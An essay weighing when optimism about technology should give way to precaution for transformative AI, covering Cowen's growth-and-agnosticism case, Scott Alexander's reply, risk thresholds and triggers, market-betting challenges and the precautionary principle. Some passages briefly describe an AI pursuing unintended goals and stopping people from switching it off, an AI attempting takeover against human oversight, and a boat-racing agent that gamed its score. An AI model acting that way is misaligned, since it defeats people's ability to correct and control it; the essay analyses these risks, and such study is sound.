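# When technological optimism should give way to precaution: the threshold argument for transformative AI

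## The argument and the terms it uses

Defenders of the threshold argument hold that fast, lightly regulated progress is the right policy for most technologies, but not for artificial intelligence (AI) once it passes some level of capability or risk. Below that level, they think people can treat AI as they treated electricity or the jet engine, building it and fixing problems as they appear. Above it, they think people should hold back until someone has shown that going ahead is safe enough.

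Many people who argue this way like technology and have little patience with predictions of doom about new inventions. So the exception needs a reason, and the reason has to pick out something about advanced AI that the printing press and the steam engine lacked. In outline:

1. Most technologies have paid off. Between them they have made human life far better.
2. Nobody could foresee their long-run effects, good or bad.
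3. When a technology did harm, people could usually correct the mistake afterwards.
4. AI above some level may take away the chance to correct mistakes.
5. So above that level the default should change, from going ahead until someone shows harm to holding back until someone shows safety.

Few people on any side dispute the first premise. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, observes that six countries, including the United States, Sweden, Chile and Indonesia, are all far better places to live than anywhere on earth was for most of history, and he credits better technology. The premise also supports growth-first reasoning, which judges policies mainly by their effect on long-run economic growth, because growth compounds and has improved most lives. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century, while one that grows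 by 1 per cent is less than three times as large. A growth-first thinker will therefore accept considerable disruption to raise annual growth by one percentage point.

The second premise is about ignorance. In *Which Future?* (2026), a talk at the Astera Institute, a research organisation, Michael Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what the press would bring. He calls the right response radical agnosticism, which means refusing to give much credence to any specific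 forecast of a radical technology's long-run effects. A radical agnostic in 1450 would have given little credence to a prediction that printing would bring religious war or modern science.

Cowen concludes that societies should go ahead with AI. Defenders of the threshold argument agree that no one knows what AI will do, but they draw a different lesson because of the third premise. Not knowing what a technology would do was tolerable as long as people could find out and adjust. After the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, broke up in mid-air three times in the 1950s, its maker strengthened the cabin, and Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in the past fifty years. Companies fix a fault quickly when their own customers suffer from it at once and can see the cause, but correction is often much slower. Asbestos and leaded petrol did their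 damage over decades, often to third parties, and millions of people suffered before the problems were corrected. Even then, there were still people around to make the correction, and they had working governments and laboratories.

The fourth premise concerns transformative AI, which means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An example would be AI that made a century's worth of medical discoveries in ten years. The definition covers changes for better or worse. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thinks hunter-gatherers lived better than people did in the agricultural revolution.

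AI of this kind might remove the chance to correct mistakes in several ways. The most familiar is loss of control: an AI system far more able than people pursues goals that nobody intended and stops anyone from switching it off. Nielsen worries more about scientific discovery. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to speed up science, and with it the discovery of cheap ways to cause destruction on a huge scale, while the defences depend on institutions that change slowly. Dependence on AI could also remove the chance to correct mistakes, without any dramatic event. In his 2026 essay *2023*, Ball imagines a model so deeply embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly picture life with it turned off. Its developer then trains a successor on data full of evidence of that dependence. Ball says nobody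 knows how much harder it would be to make the successor behave.

The most extreme of these possibilities is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, but the Second World War does not, because the survivors rebuilt. The book *Calamity Theory* criticises the definition for setting the bar so high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sets this category apart because human attitudes to danger developed by trial and error, through long experience of poisonous foods, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, and nothing comparable has prepared people for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. A long run of good outcomes is also weak evidence about this kind of harm. As the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Existential risk* observes, people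 cannot infer the chance of extinction from the past, because anyone alive to look will find that extinction has not happened, however likely it was.

The fifth premise is that we should take precautions, which means restricting or delaying an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the possible harm is very large or irreversible. For example, a town might close a bridge while engineers are still examining a crack. Getting from the fourth premise to the fifth requires assuming that losing the chance to correct mistakes is so bad that even a modest probability of it outweighs the gains from going ahead. People often leave this assumption unstated. It need not mean accepting maximin, the much stricter rule of always picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone might think AI has a 90% chance of being the best invention in history and still find the remaining 10%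 too much to accept.

In the same interview, however, Ball worries that attempts to control the AI revolution will lock societies into a bad arrangement and bring about the world they were trying to avoid. If he is right, both precaution and its absence risk irreversible loss, and a defender of the fifth premise has to say which loss is larger and more likely.

### Why a good record is not enough

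A shorter argument goes directly from the first premise to the conclusion that AI will be good, because technology has been good and AI is technology. Yglesias calls this the techno-optimist's fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that every individual technology is good from the accurate observation that technological progress has been an enormous net benefit. He kept abandoning drafts about it because he doubted that anybody believed it. Then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Yglesias read as an attempt to turn general enthusiasm for progress into support for a headlong rush to superintelligence.

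One of his counterexamples is that making medicines is very beneficial, but the past decade's productivity gains in making fentanyl, a powerful opioid, have been bad. Another is the cigarette, which he thinks was not a good invention, although learning to dry herbs and make matches was good. He largely sides with the optimists on nuclear power, because activists in the 1970s overstated the dangers and pushed regulation so far that new plants stopped being economic. But he adds that the best amount of regulation was more than zero.

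One reader replied under the article that techno-optimists accept that not every technology is good, but think activists and officials are bad at judging which ones aren't. This position is better than the one Yglesias attacks, and his examples don't refute it. But it concerns who should decide, and gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

The fallacy comes from the choice of reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to set a base rate for a new one. "Technology" covers ploughs, vaccines, computer viruses and nerve gas, so an average across all of them is very weak evidence about the next technology.

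None of this shows that AI is an exception. Exposing the fallacy removes a bad argument for treating AI as safe, but it gives no more reason to think AI is an exception than to think solar panels are. Cigarettes and fentanyl are not exceptions of the right kind either, because although they have killed a great many people, governments can still tax them, restrict them and pay for treatment. Nor does choosing a gloomier reference class settle the matter. Yglesias compares superintelligence to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology, and recalls what ocean-going ships meant for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. But the base rate looks terrible only if AI is classed as an alien arrival, and looks fine if it is classed as software. The presumption in favour of technology can survive as a rule of thumb that has exceptions, like the rule against lying. Overriding it requires defending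 the fourth premise with facts about AI itself.

### The threshold and the trigger

Even if somebody identified the level of AI capability at which precaution should replace optimism, people would still need a way to tell that AI was getting close to it. The underlying threshold is the change in the world that makes precaution right, such as losing the ability to correct mistakes. A trigger is an observable sign, such as a test result, that the change is near.

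Officials track the risk of flooding in riverside homes with a gauge that may stand miles away. The US National Weather Service defines flood stage as the gauge height above which rising water begins to create a hazard to lives, property or commerce, and it links its warnings to that height. It also defines an action stage, the reading at which people need to start preparing. Some people may have to evacuate in a moderate flood, and many have to in a major one. The gauge reading is a useful stand-in for the harm itself because anyone can read it and because past floods have taught people what tends to follow.

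AI has no such history of catastrophes from which to set a trigger, or even to estimate a frequency. Flood forecasters in Alaska have few gauges, and a single one may have to represent an entire river basin. Where they know of few specific impacts, they can still use frequency, and they assume that a flood of the size that comes every 50 to 100 years will be a major one. Whoever picks a trigger for AI has to rely on a theory of how a catastrophe would come about. If the theory is wrong, the trigger may raise a false alarm or miss a danger that develops in a way it does not measure.

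People have proposed four kinds of threshold. Some set it at a probability of catastrophe too high for the expected benefits to justify. Legislators have set it at an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI companies base it on tested capability, and promise stronger safeguards once a model shows a defined degree of dangerous ability. Others set it at the automation of AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

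The first of these is the closest to the underlying threshold but the hardest to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, borrow from industries that already set limits on risk, defined as the likelihood and severity of harm combined. In British nuclear regulation, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions. Instead, they propose that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, identify the capabilities that would push the risk above it, and use those capabilities as the triggers. Companies that skip the first step tend to consider only whether a capability could cause great harm, and neglect how likely that is.

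In their view, training compute should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. It is easy to measure early on, but it indicates harm only indirectly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that better algorithms can deliver the same capability with less compute. Automation of AI research is harder to classify. It is a possible trigger because observers can at least partly measure it, but it may also be part of the danger, because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and fix mistakes.

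### Optimists who accept the conditional

The argument's conclusion applies only to AI above the threshold. A person can accept all five premises and still think that today's systems fall well below it, or even that no AI system will ever reach it.

Ball comes close to that last view. He thinks the effect of technology on people has been "overwhelmingly good, on average", and he opposes pauses and bans. He also expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within a decade. Yet he writes that if he believed an AI system could go overnight from humanity's present knowledge of molecular nanoengineering (building things molecule by molecule) to complete mastery, he too would support a ban on AI development. He therefore accepts that such a leap would justify a ban, but denies that it will happen.

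His reason is that intelligence is not the same as knowledge. If a dry planet were about to gain an atmosphere and rain, no calculation could show exactly where its rivers would lie in 50 years any sooner than waiting would. He thinks much of the world is like that, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time and money. Other knowledge is spread among the employees of organisations such as the chipmaker TSMC, with no one person holding all of it. An AI system trying to take over the world would need capital and hidden knowledge, and would repeatedly encounter human oversight.

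A reader objected that takeover requires far less than the ability to predict rivers. People already run an economy that builds the most complicated machines in the world, and they do it without that kind of foresight. AI systems that could do all the same work might not need people. This objection seems fair. Ball gives good grounds for doubting that AI will be omniscient, but not for thinking that it will stop short of what human organisations already do. Neither Ball nor the objection establishes whether AI will get that far.

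Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the threshold much nearer. In his speech "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*), he describes himself as a "true technology optimist" and as "deeply afraid". He uses "technology optimist" to mean someone who expects that people can build artificial general intelligence and that it may arrive soon, so the term is mostly a forecast of how far AI will go. He is also hopeful about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, but does not take success for granted. One source of his fear is an AI system that he and a colleague wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. Instead of finishing the race in a boat-racing game, it repeatedly drove its boat in circles and set it on fire because that earned the highest score. Another source is that AI systems have begun to help design their successors.

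By May 2026, Clark thought an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He called building AI one of the best ways for humanity to advance, but said slowing it down would likely be good if there were an elegant way to do it. Without a coordinated global slowdown, he expected rival companies and countries to carry on at speed. Anthropic, which he co-founded, is one of those companies, which is a reason to treat his account of the competition with some care. But the competition is a real difficulty for the fifth premise, because people can agree that the default should change even when none of them can change it alone.

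## Tyler Cowen's case for growth and agnosticism, and Scott Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen would keep the default of going ahead with new technology, including AI, although he says nobody knows where AI will lead. He set out his reasons for putting growth first in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In a March 2023 blog post, he recommended radical agnosticism and gave his reasons for treating AI like any other technology. The book includes an exception, but he made little use of it in the post.

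### Growth with a proviso

The book starts from compounding, which steadily widens the gap between an economy growing at 1 per cent a year and one growing at 2 per cent. After two centuries the slower economy is about 7 times its original size and the faster one about 52 times. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asks what would have happened if people a thousand years ago had not cared about their descendants and had accepted growth one percentage point lower. He answers that everyone alive today would be in extreme poverty, with a life expectancy of perhaps 40.

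Economists often hesitate to call one policy better than another, because almost every policy leaves somebody worse off. Cowen thinks growth avoids this problem. Over a few generations it can make one society three to five times richer than another, and he takes it as obvious that the richer one is better, as people show by where they try to migrate.

Growth a century away means little to someone who discounts the future heavily, as companies do when they value a cash flow. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, five cents today is worth about $25 trillion in 500 years. Cowen accepts such rates for a small project inside a firm, but he wants a rate of about zero for the well-being of whole societies, because otherwise five cents now could outweigh saving the world a few centuries from now. He compares future people to astronauts who leave at close to the speed of light and return in the distant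 future having aged only a little. He sees no reason to care less about the astronauts' safety just because their ship is faster.

Cowen holds that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. His example is torturing and killing babies, which would be wrong even if it raised the growth rate. He told Wiblin that he hardly argues for rights in the book and includes them as a placeholder. Within those limits, he wants societies to make pursuing growth a rule and not reconsider it case by case, because each departure leaves the distant future much worse off.

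Cowen's doctrine depends on the distant future, about which people know little, and he presents this difficulty in its strongest form. Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's days, which affects which children they conceive and perhaps whether a future Hitler is born. If every trivial act has enormous consequences that nobody can foresee, judging acts by their consequences looks hopeless. Cowen answers that these effects are "froth", and that a goal as large as making the whole future much better off stands out above them in expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. As an illustration, he said that if history had a 37 per cent chance of going backwards and a 63 per cent chance of progress, progress would still dominate the calculation.

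Cowen wants societies to maximise the rate of *sustainable* economic growth. Wiblin asked why he focused on raising the rate rather than on keeping it from ever falling to zero. Cowen replied that "sustainable" covers both, because if growth goes to zero "you're knocked out of the box". Earlier drafts of the book had much more about existential risk. He cut that material because Richard Posner and others had written on the subject, and said he had never repudiated it. He also thought growth and safety usually go together, because poor countries get conquered and a stagnant one may be unable to afford the science that would protect it from an asteroid.

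"Usually" leaves room for cases where they diverge, and a small calculation shows what the proviso then requires. Suppose, as an absurdly extreme case, that holding AI back for five years stopped all economic growth for those years. At 2 per cent growth, output at every later date would be about 9 per cent lower than it would have been. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers expected output at every later date by 10 per cent, so a delay that removed that risk entirely would be slightly worthwhile. If the risk were only 0.1 per cent, the delay would do far more harm than good. Waiting would sacrifice more output if AI sped up growth, but a follower of *Stubborn Attachments* would still need at least a rough idea of how likely extinction is.

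In the same interview, Wiblin raised a case rather like AI. He asked Cowen about using genetic engineering to redesign human personality, which might make people peaceful or easy to dominate. Cowen said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He reasoned that if civilisation was on an acceptable path and something possibly more important than nuclear weapons was about to happen to it, people should probably worry more than they cheer. He added that it might all work out wonderfully. So in 2018 he treated agnosticism about a radical technology as a reason for concern. Five years later he no longer thought civilisation could stay on its present path.

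### From the printing press to the plunge

Cowen begins his post on Marginal Revolution by claiming that nearly everyone alive has lived in a bubble "outside of history". For most of their lives, the United States dominated much of the world, Americans were fairly safe, and no truly radical technology arrived. He thinks AI is ending the last of these conditions and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the other two.

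Cowen uses the printing press to show what a return to history might be like. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and, he suggests, contributed to the religious wars of the 17th century. He says anyone replaying history would still accept it without hesitating. His other example is fire. A cautious person could have correctly objected that fire kills people, but it was still good that our ancestors went ahead. Nobody could have worked out beforehand whether the benefits of either technology would outweigh the harms.

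Cowen concludes that if nobody can foresee such changes, every specific scenario is unlikely, including the ones in which AI kills everyone, and that it is a mistake to debate those scenarios on their proponents' terms. He also thinks people grow more pessimistic the longer they debate, because destroying is easier than creating. A story in which everything blows up takes one sentence, while a story in which things go well requires somebody to explain how everything fits together. This seems right as psychology. In 1900 anyone could have described farm labourers losing their jobs to machines, but nobody could have described the work their great-grandchildren would do.

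Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain about whether it could land. He replies that the old stability will end whatever people decide about AI, so the question is whether they get something in return. He argues that AI would give them far more intelligence to draw on, help against other existential risks and, he hopes, a longer period of American leadership. He also wonders whether a civilisation that lacked the confidence to face more intelligence would survive anyway, and concludes that "we should take the plunge."

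Cowen still wants people to work on alignment, and he has paid for some of that work through Emergent Ventures, his philanthropic fund. But he sees alignment work as the kind of improvement people make to every technology, and he does not make its success a condition for going ahead with AI.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reduces the argument to two steps: nobody has any idea how AI will go, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander also thinks it will probably be fine, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 33 per cent, but he objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty. He considers three stronger versions of the argument and rejects them all.

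The first candidate relies on a base rate. Things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence to the contrary, people should assume AI won't either. Alexander asks his readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't be comforting. No alien starship has ever killed humanity, but none has ever come, so there is no record from which to calculate a base rate.

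One can always estimate the risk from a record of something similar. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0 per cent. But Alexander can answer that a more intelligent species has arisen from a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and that the new species wiped out the old one every time. That suggests a rate of about 100 per cent. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange reference class tennis and advise against it.

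Both records have faults. The first can only contain inventions that left somebody alive to count them. The second treats evolution as if it were invention, but *Homo habilis* did not build *Homo erectus*, and where one population gradually turned into another, nobody wiped anybody out. Alexander only needs the second record to cancel the first, and it does that well enough. People still need some estimate, and they could try combining the two records. Someone who thought AI was 95 per cent likely to behave like an ordinary invention and 5 per cent likely to behave like a successor species would put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. That figure is simply the probability they gave to the successor-species case, which they can't get by counting past cases. It has to come from facts about AI, such as whether it pursues goals of its own.

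Alexander's second candidate, the closest to Cowen's own words, is that things could go in perhaps a hundred ways and death is only one of them, so the chance of death is 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, the starship is nothing to worry about either, since the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, customers for uranium, or long dead. Adding more possibilities to the list could bring the estimated danger below 0.5 per cent. The argument depends on treating every possibility as equally likely and equally specific. But "the aliens want to study us" covers an enormous range of cases, while Alexander's contrasting example, in which the aliens' religion requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years, is far more specific.

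The third candidate is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either. He says people have to make a best guess when proof is missing. For example, a drug that nobody has tested against cancer probably doesn't work, because most things don't cure cancer.

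Alexander then offers his own rule, which is weaker than the rest of his reply. He says that someone who is totally uncertain whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should say 50 per cent, and that anyone who gives another number must have some reason for it. This works for a single question in made-up words, but with several possibilities the answer depends on how someone divides them up. If the options are extinction, a golden age and something in between, equal shares give extinction by AI one third. If someone asks separately whether AI will wipe out humanity with a disease, with robot armies or by ruining the farmland, giving each 50 per cent adds up to 150 per cent, although only one of them can be the cause. Alexander made the same complaint about the list of alien visits.

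Alexander's own figure of 33 per cent does not come from this rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a great deal. He can still fairly ask anyone who calls a risk low to give a reason, because they have made an estimate. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander asks whether that means 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent. By the standard of *Stubborn Attachments*, the difference could decide whether to go ahead. Cowen could avoid the question only by choosing without probabilities, as maximin requires, and he doesn't propose that.

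### What an agnostic can still predict

Cowen says that every *specific* scenario is unlikely, and his examples support this. But people can be very bad at predicting details and still be fairly good at predicting outcomes. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Someone who watched the first people master fire might have guessed that they would multiply, take land from other animals and remake it to suit themselves.

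Defenders of the threshold argument make this kind of claim about AI. They expect that systems which think faster and better than people and pursue their own goals would end up in charge, much as people ended up in charge of the other apes. Someone can expect this without believing any particular story about how it would happen.

Some defenders go further and argue that most possible minds, or most possible arrangements of the world, would be fatal to human beings, so disaster will follow unless somebody aims very precisely. This repeats the mistake in the list of alien visits. Companies train their systems largely on human writing and keep the versions that people find useful, rather than picking a mind at random from all the possible ones. To find out how much safer this makes the systems, we would have to study the training rather than count possible minds.

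Cowen's side can find better support in David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that people learn what causes what from experience and cannot work it out by examining their ideas. The claim that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity is about cause and effect, and nobody has any experience of such a system. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Cowen jokingly makes the same complaint about nine-part arguments that rest on eight new concepts from an eleven-year-old discussion on LessWrong. Even if each of nine steps is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument is only 39 per cent likely to hold.

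A 39 per cent chance of extinction would hardly be reassuring, though, and the risk increases if there are several routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. So the estimate depends a good deal on whether disaster requires one long chain of steps or could happen through any of many short ones.

Hume's view gives people a reason to hold a wide range of estimates, rather than a low one, and to pay more attention to experiments on real systems than to arguments about imaginary ones. A wide range also sets a minimum for the overall estimate. Someone who admits a one in ten chance that future evidence will justify a risk of 5 per cent must, to be consistent, put the risk at 0.5 per cent or more today. The same caution applies to Cowen's claim in the post that the good from AI will considerably outweigh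 the bad, since nobody has experience of that either. He might answer that people have centuries of experience of technology in general, but that is the base-rate argument Alexander objects to.

The agnostic view still has able defenders. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz points to two forecasts. In 2023, nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. In another study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. Véliz says predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". The two groups forecast different events over different periods, which explains part of the gap but surely not most of it.

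Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she is not completely agnostic. Her doubts about forecasting do not lead her to favor taking the plunge. She compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money, and says the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. People who are equally agnostic about AI can still disagree about how much to trust those building it.

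Alexander has reduced the assumptions his argument needs. The psychologist Steven Pinker had complained that prophets of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises until it becomes omniscience. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will exceed human intelligence. He says his argument requires nothing more philosophically doubtful than that. This answers the complaint about omniscience and puts the threshold at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than people. To argue that catastrophe would follow, he still has to show what such systems would try to do and why nobody could stop them.

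### If the old world is ending anyway

Alexander is unfair to Cowen in one respect. He quotes the 2023 post at length but leaves out the passage about stasis, so Cowen seems to jump from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine". Cowen had argued that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and that with AI they at least get something in return. Nothing in Alexander's reply contradicts this argument.

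There is a fairly good answer to the argument that the world will not stand still. It certainly won't, but some kinds of change are more dangerous than others. A world with a war over Taiwan and no superintelligence would be frightening and hard to predict, but it would probably still contain people who could learn from what had gone wrong. Defenders of the threshold argument worry about losing that ability. Even if AI must arrive eventually, people can still ask for safety checks to be finished first.

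One of Cowen's two available replies is that AI makes the total danger smaller. In *Sam Altman's exit*, a newspaper column from November 2023, he calls AI no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war, and expects it to reduce existential risk overall because better science helps people deal with the other threats. He concedes that there is no scientific way to measure whether the total risk goes up or down. The natural threats add little support to his case. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, so waiting ten or twenty years for safer AI would add almost nothing to the risk from asteroids. His argument would have to rest on nuclear war and engineered diseases, which are much more pressing. But he admits that AI may also help terrorists make a biological weapon, and he offers no estimate of whether it would help the defenders more.

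His other reply is that nobody can stop AI. In the 2023 post he saw no prospect of international cooperation, and in the column he proposed replacing the question "What is your 'p' for doom?" with "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" In an August 2026 article, he still answered "Not much" to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He accepts that AI may be a financial bubble and that big AI companies could go bankrupt, but he expects the foundation on which companies build AI models to keep growing, as Amazon and Google did after the dot-com crash.

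He may be right, but this is a forecast about companies and governments over a period of years, and in 2023 he wrote that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term outcomes of radical technological change. He also makes other forecasts fairly freely. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a New York conference that AI will not bring mass unemployment but will change most jobs, and that adjusting will be costly. In practice, he seems to apply his agnosticism much more strictly to extinction than to labour markets or politics.

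Predicting that nobody can slow down also makes that outcome more likely, since each company or country that believes the prediction has less reason to hold back. Cowen told Wiblin in Conversations with Tyler that pessimistic views can help bring about what they predict, and he could apply that to pessimism about cooperation. The Irish Times reported that by September 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, had both backed calls to slow the pace. Their support is far from an actual slowdown, but it is more than Cowen's view would have led anyone to expect.

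The no-stasis premise still has some force. If a slowdown is impossible, defenders of the threshold argument who win the debate about the default can only work on making AI safer as it arrives, which Cowen already supports.

### The challenge to name a trade

Cowen also challenges people who worry about AI by asking what they have done with their money. In the November 2023 column, he observed that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom. Risk premiums, the extra returns investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high. He argued that if AI were going to end the world, there would probably be a period beforehand when someone who saw it coming could profit from the turmoil.

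Cowen returned to the point in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen tells worriers to keep their shares and buy put options that are well "out of the money". A put lets its owner sell at a fixed price. If a share index stands at 100, a put at 70 pays nothing unless the index falls below 70, and pays 30 if it falls to 40. Such puts are cheap because they pay only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and, if the crash never comes, treating the money as the price of a mistaken insurance policy. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm when the owner could cash in before anyone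 dies. Since hardly any worriers buy the puts, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be that bad.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will transform the economy and has some chance of causing extinction. The extinction risk shapes their politics, but the economic transformation matters far more to a portfolio. An investor who disagreed with them about markets would think AI was a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

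Cowen would not accept this, because he had already ruled out long positions as evidence. Somebody who buys Nvidia and turns out to be wrong about AI can still expect an ordinary return, so buying it takes little conviction. A post on the blog Strange Loop Canon adds that investors make money by holding an unpopular view that others later come to share, and that it is odd for the worriers to be sure nobody else will see the danger until everyone dies.

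The danger could come suddenly, or while profits were still rising. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an unsigned column about the challenge, sorts AI's dangers by whether anyone can trade on them. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped to more than double the share price of the security firm CrowdStrike in six months. Someone worried about fraud could also bet against the debts of regional banks, which may be easy targets. Insurance is harder to find because insurers have no past record for pricing AI's newer dangers, and several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such dangers from their policies. No one can buy protection against extinction, because the seller would not survive to pay the claim.

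Cowen's challenge is therefore strongest against people who predict a series of visible disasters before the final one. They ought to own some puts or be able to explain why the price is too high. The challenge is much weaker against people who expect AI companies to grow richer right up until humans lose control of the companies' systems.

People can bet on extinction itself if the optimist pays first, as Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea that AI will kill everyone, gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting AI doom, and says nobody else had accepted the terms until Colburn did.

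The reason lies in the terms. Leaving interest aside, Colburn breaks even only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is 50 per cent. Someone who put it at 10 per cent should promise to repay no more than about $278, which is roughly the total repayment on a $250 loan over three and a half years at 3 per cent interest. Even a convinced pessimist would do better to borrow from a bank, since that debt would also go uncollected if the world ended. Caplan makes a similar point and says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is awkward for people who think the end is near and nearly certain, but we can infer very little from it about people who put the risk at 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk is enough for the threshold argument.

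Even a perfect record of everyone's trades would show only what worriers believe, not whether they are right. The argument from market prices goes further, taking calm markets as evidence about AI itself. That argument is hard for Cowen to make, because he also expects AI to overturn most people's "apple carts", and by his own description the markets of 2023 showed no sign of that either. And if nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, neither can investors.

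## The general conditions for precaution: ruin, irreversibility and the worst case

Cowen and Alexander drew different lessons from not knowing where AI will lead. Regulators had already faced similar uncertainty about pesticides, reactors and new medicines, and many governments responded with the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats two well-known wordings as typical. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement, from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists in Wisconsin, also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

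The Rio wording only requires governments not to wait for certainty before acting, and people already take everyday precautions, such as buying smoke alarms, without certainty. The Wingspread wording changes the default as defenders of the threshold argument want for advanced AI, but applies that change to every activity that might do harm.

### Why a general principle gives no direction

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version as a truism but rejects the strong one as unworkable, rather than as too cautious. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option, including doing nothing.

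A regulator who demands long trials before approving a drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting for the drug. A government that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may cost so much that some water companies close and their customers dig wells containing even more arsenic. Some economists estimate that society loses one life for every $7 million to $15 million it spends on regulation, because the spending leaves people with less money, and poorer people tend to die younger. Others dispute those figures, but anyone who guards against unproven harms would also have to guard against the possibility that the expense of regulation causes deaths.

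Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes a precaution that backfired. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen, but decades passed before anyone understood that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. Someone judging a new AI system can picture the damage it might do more easily than the patients it might help to cure.

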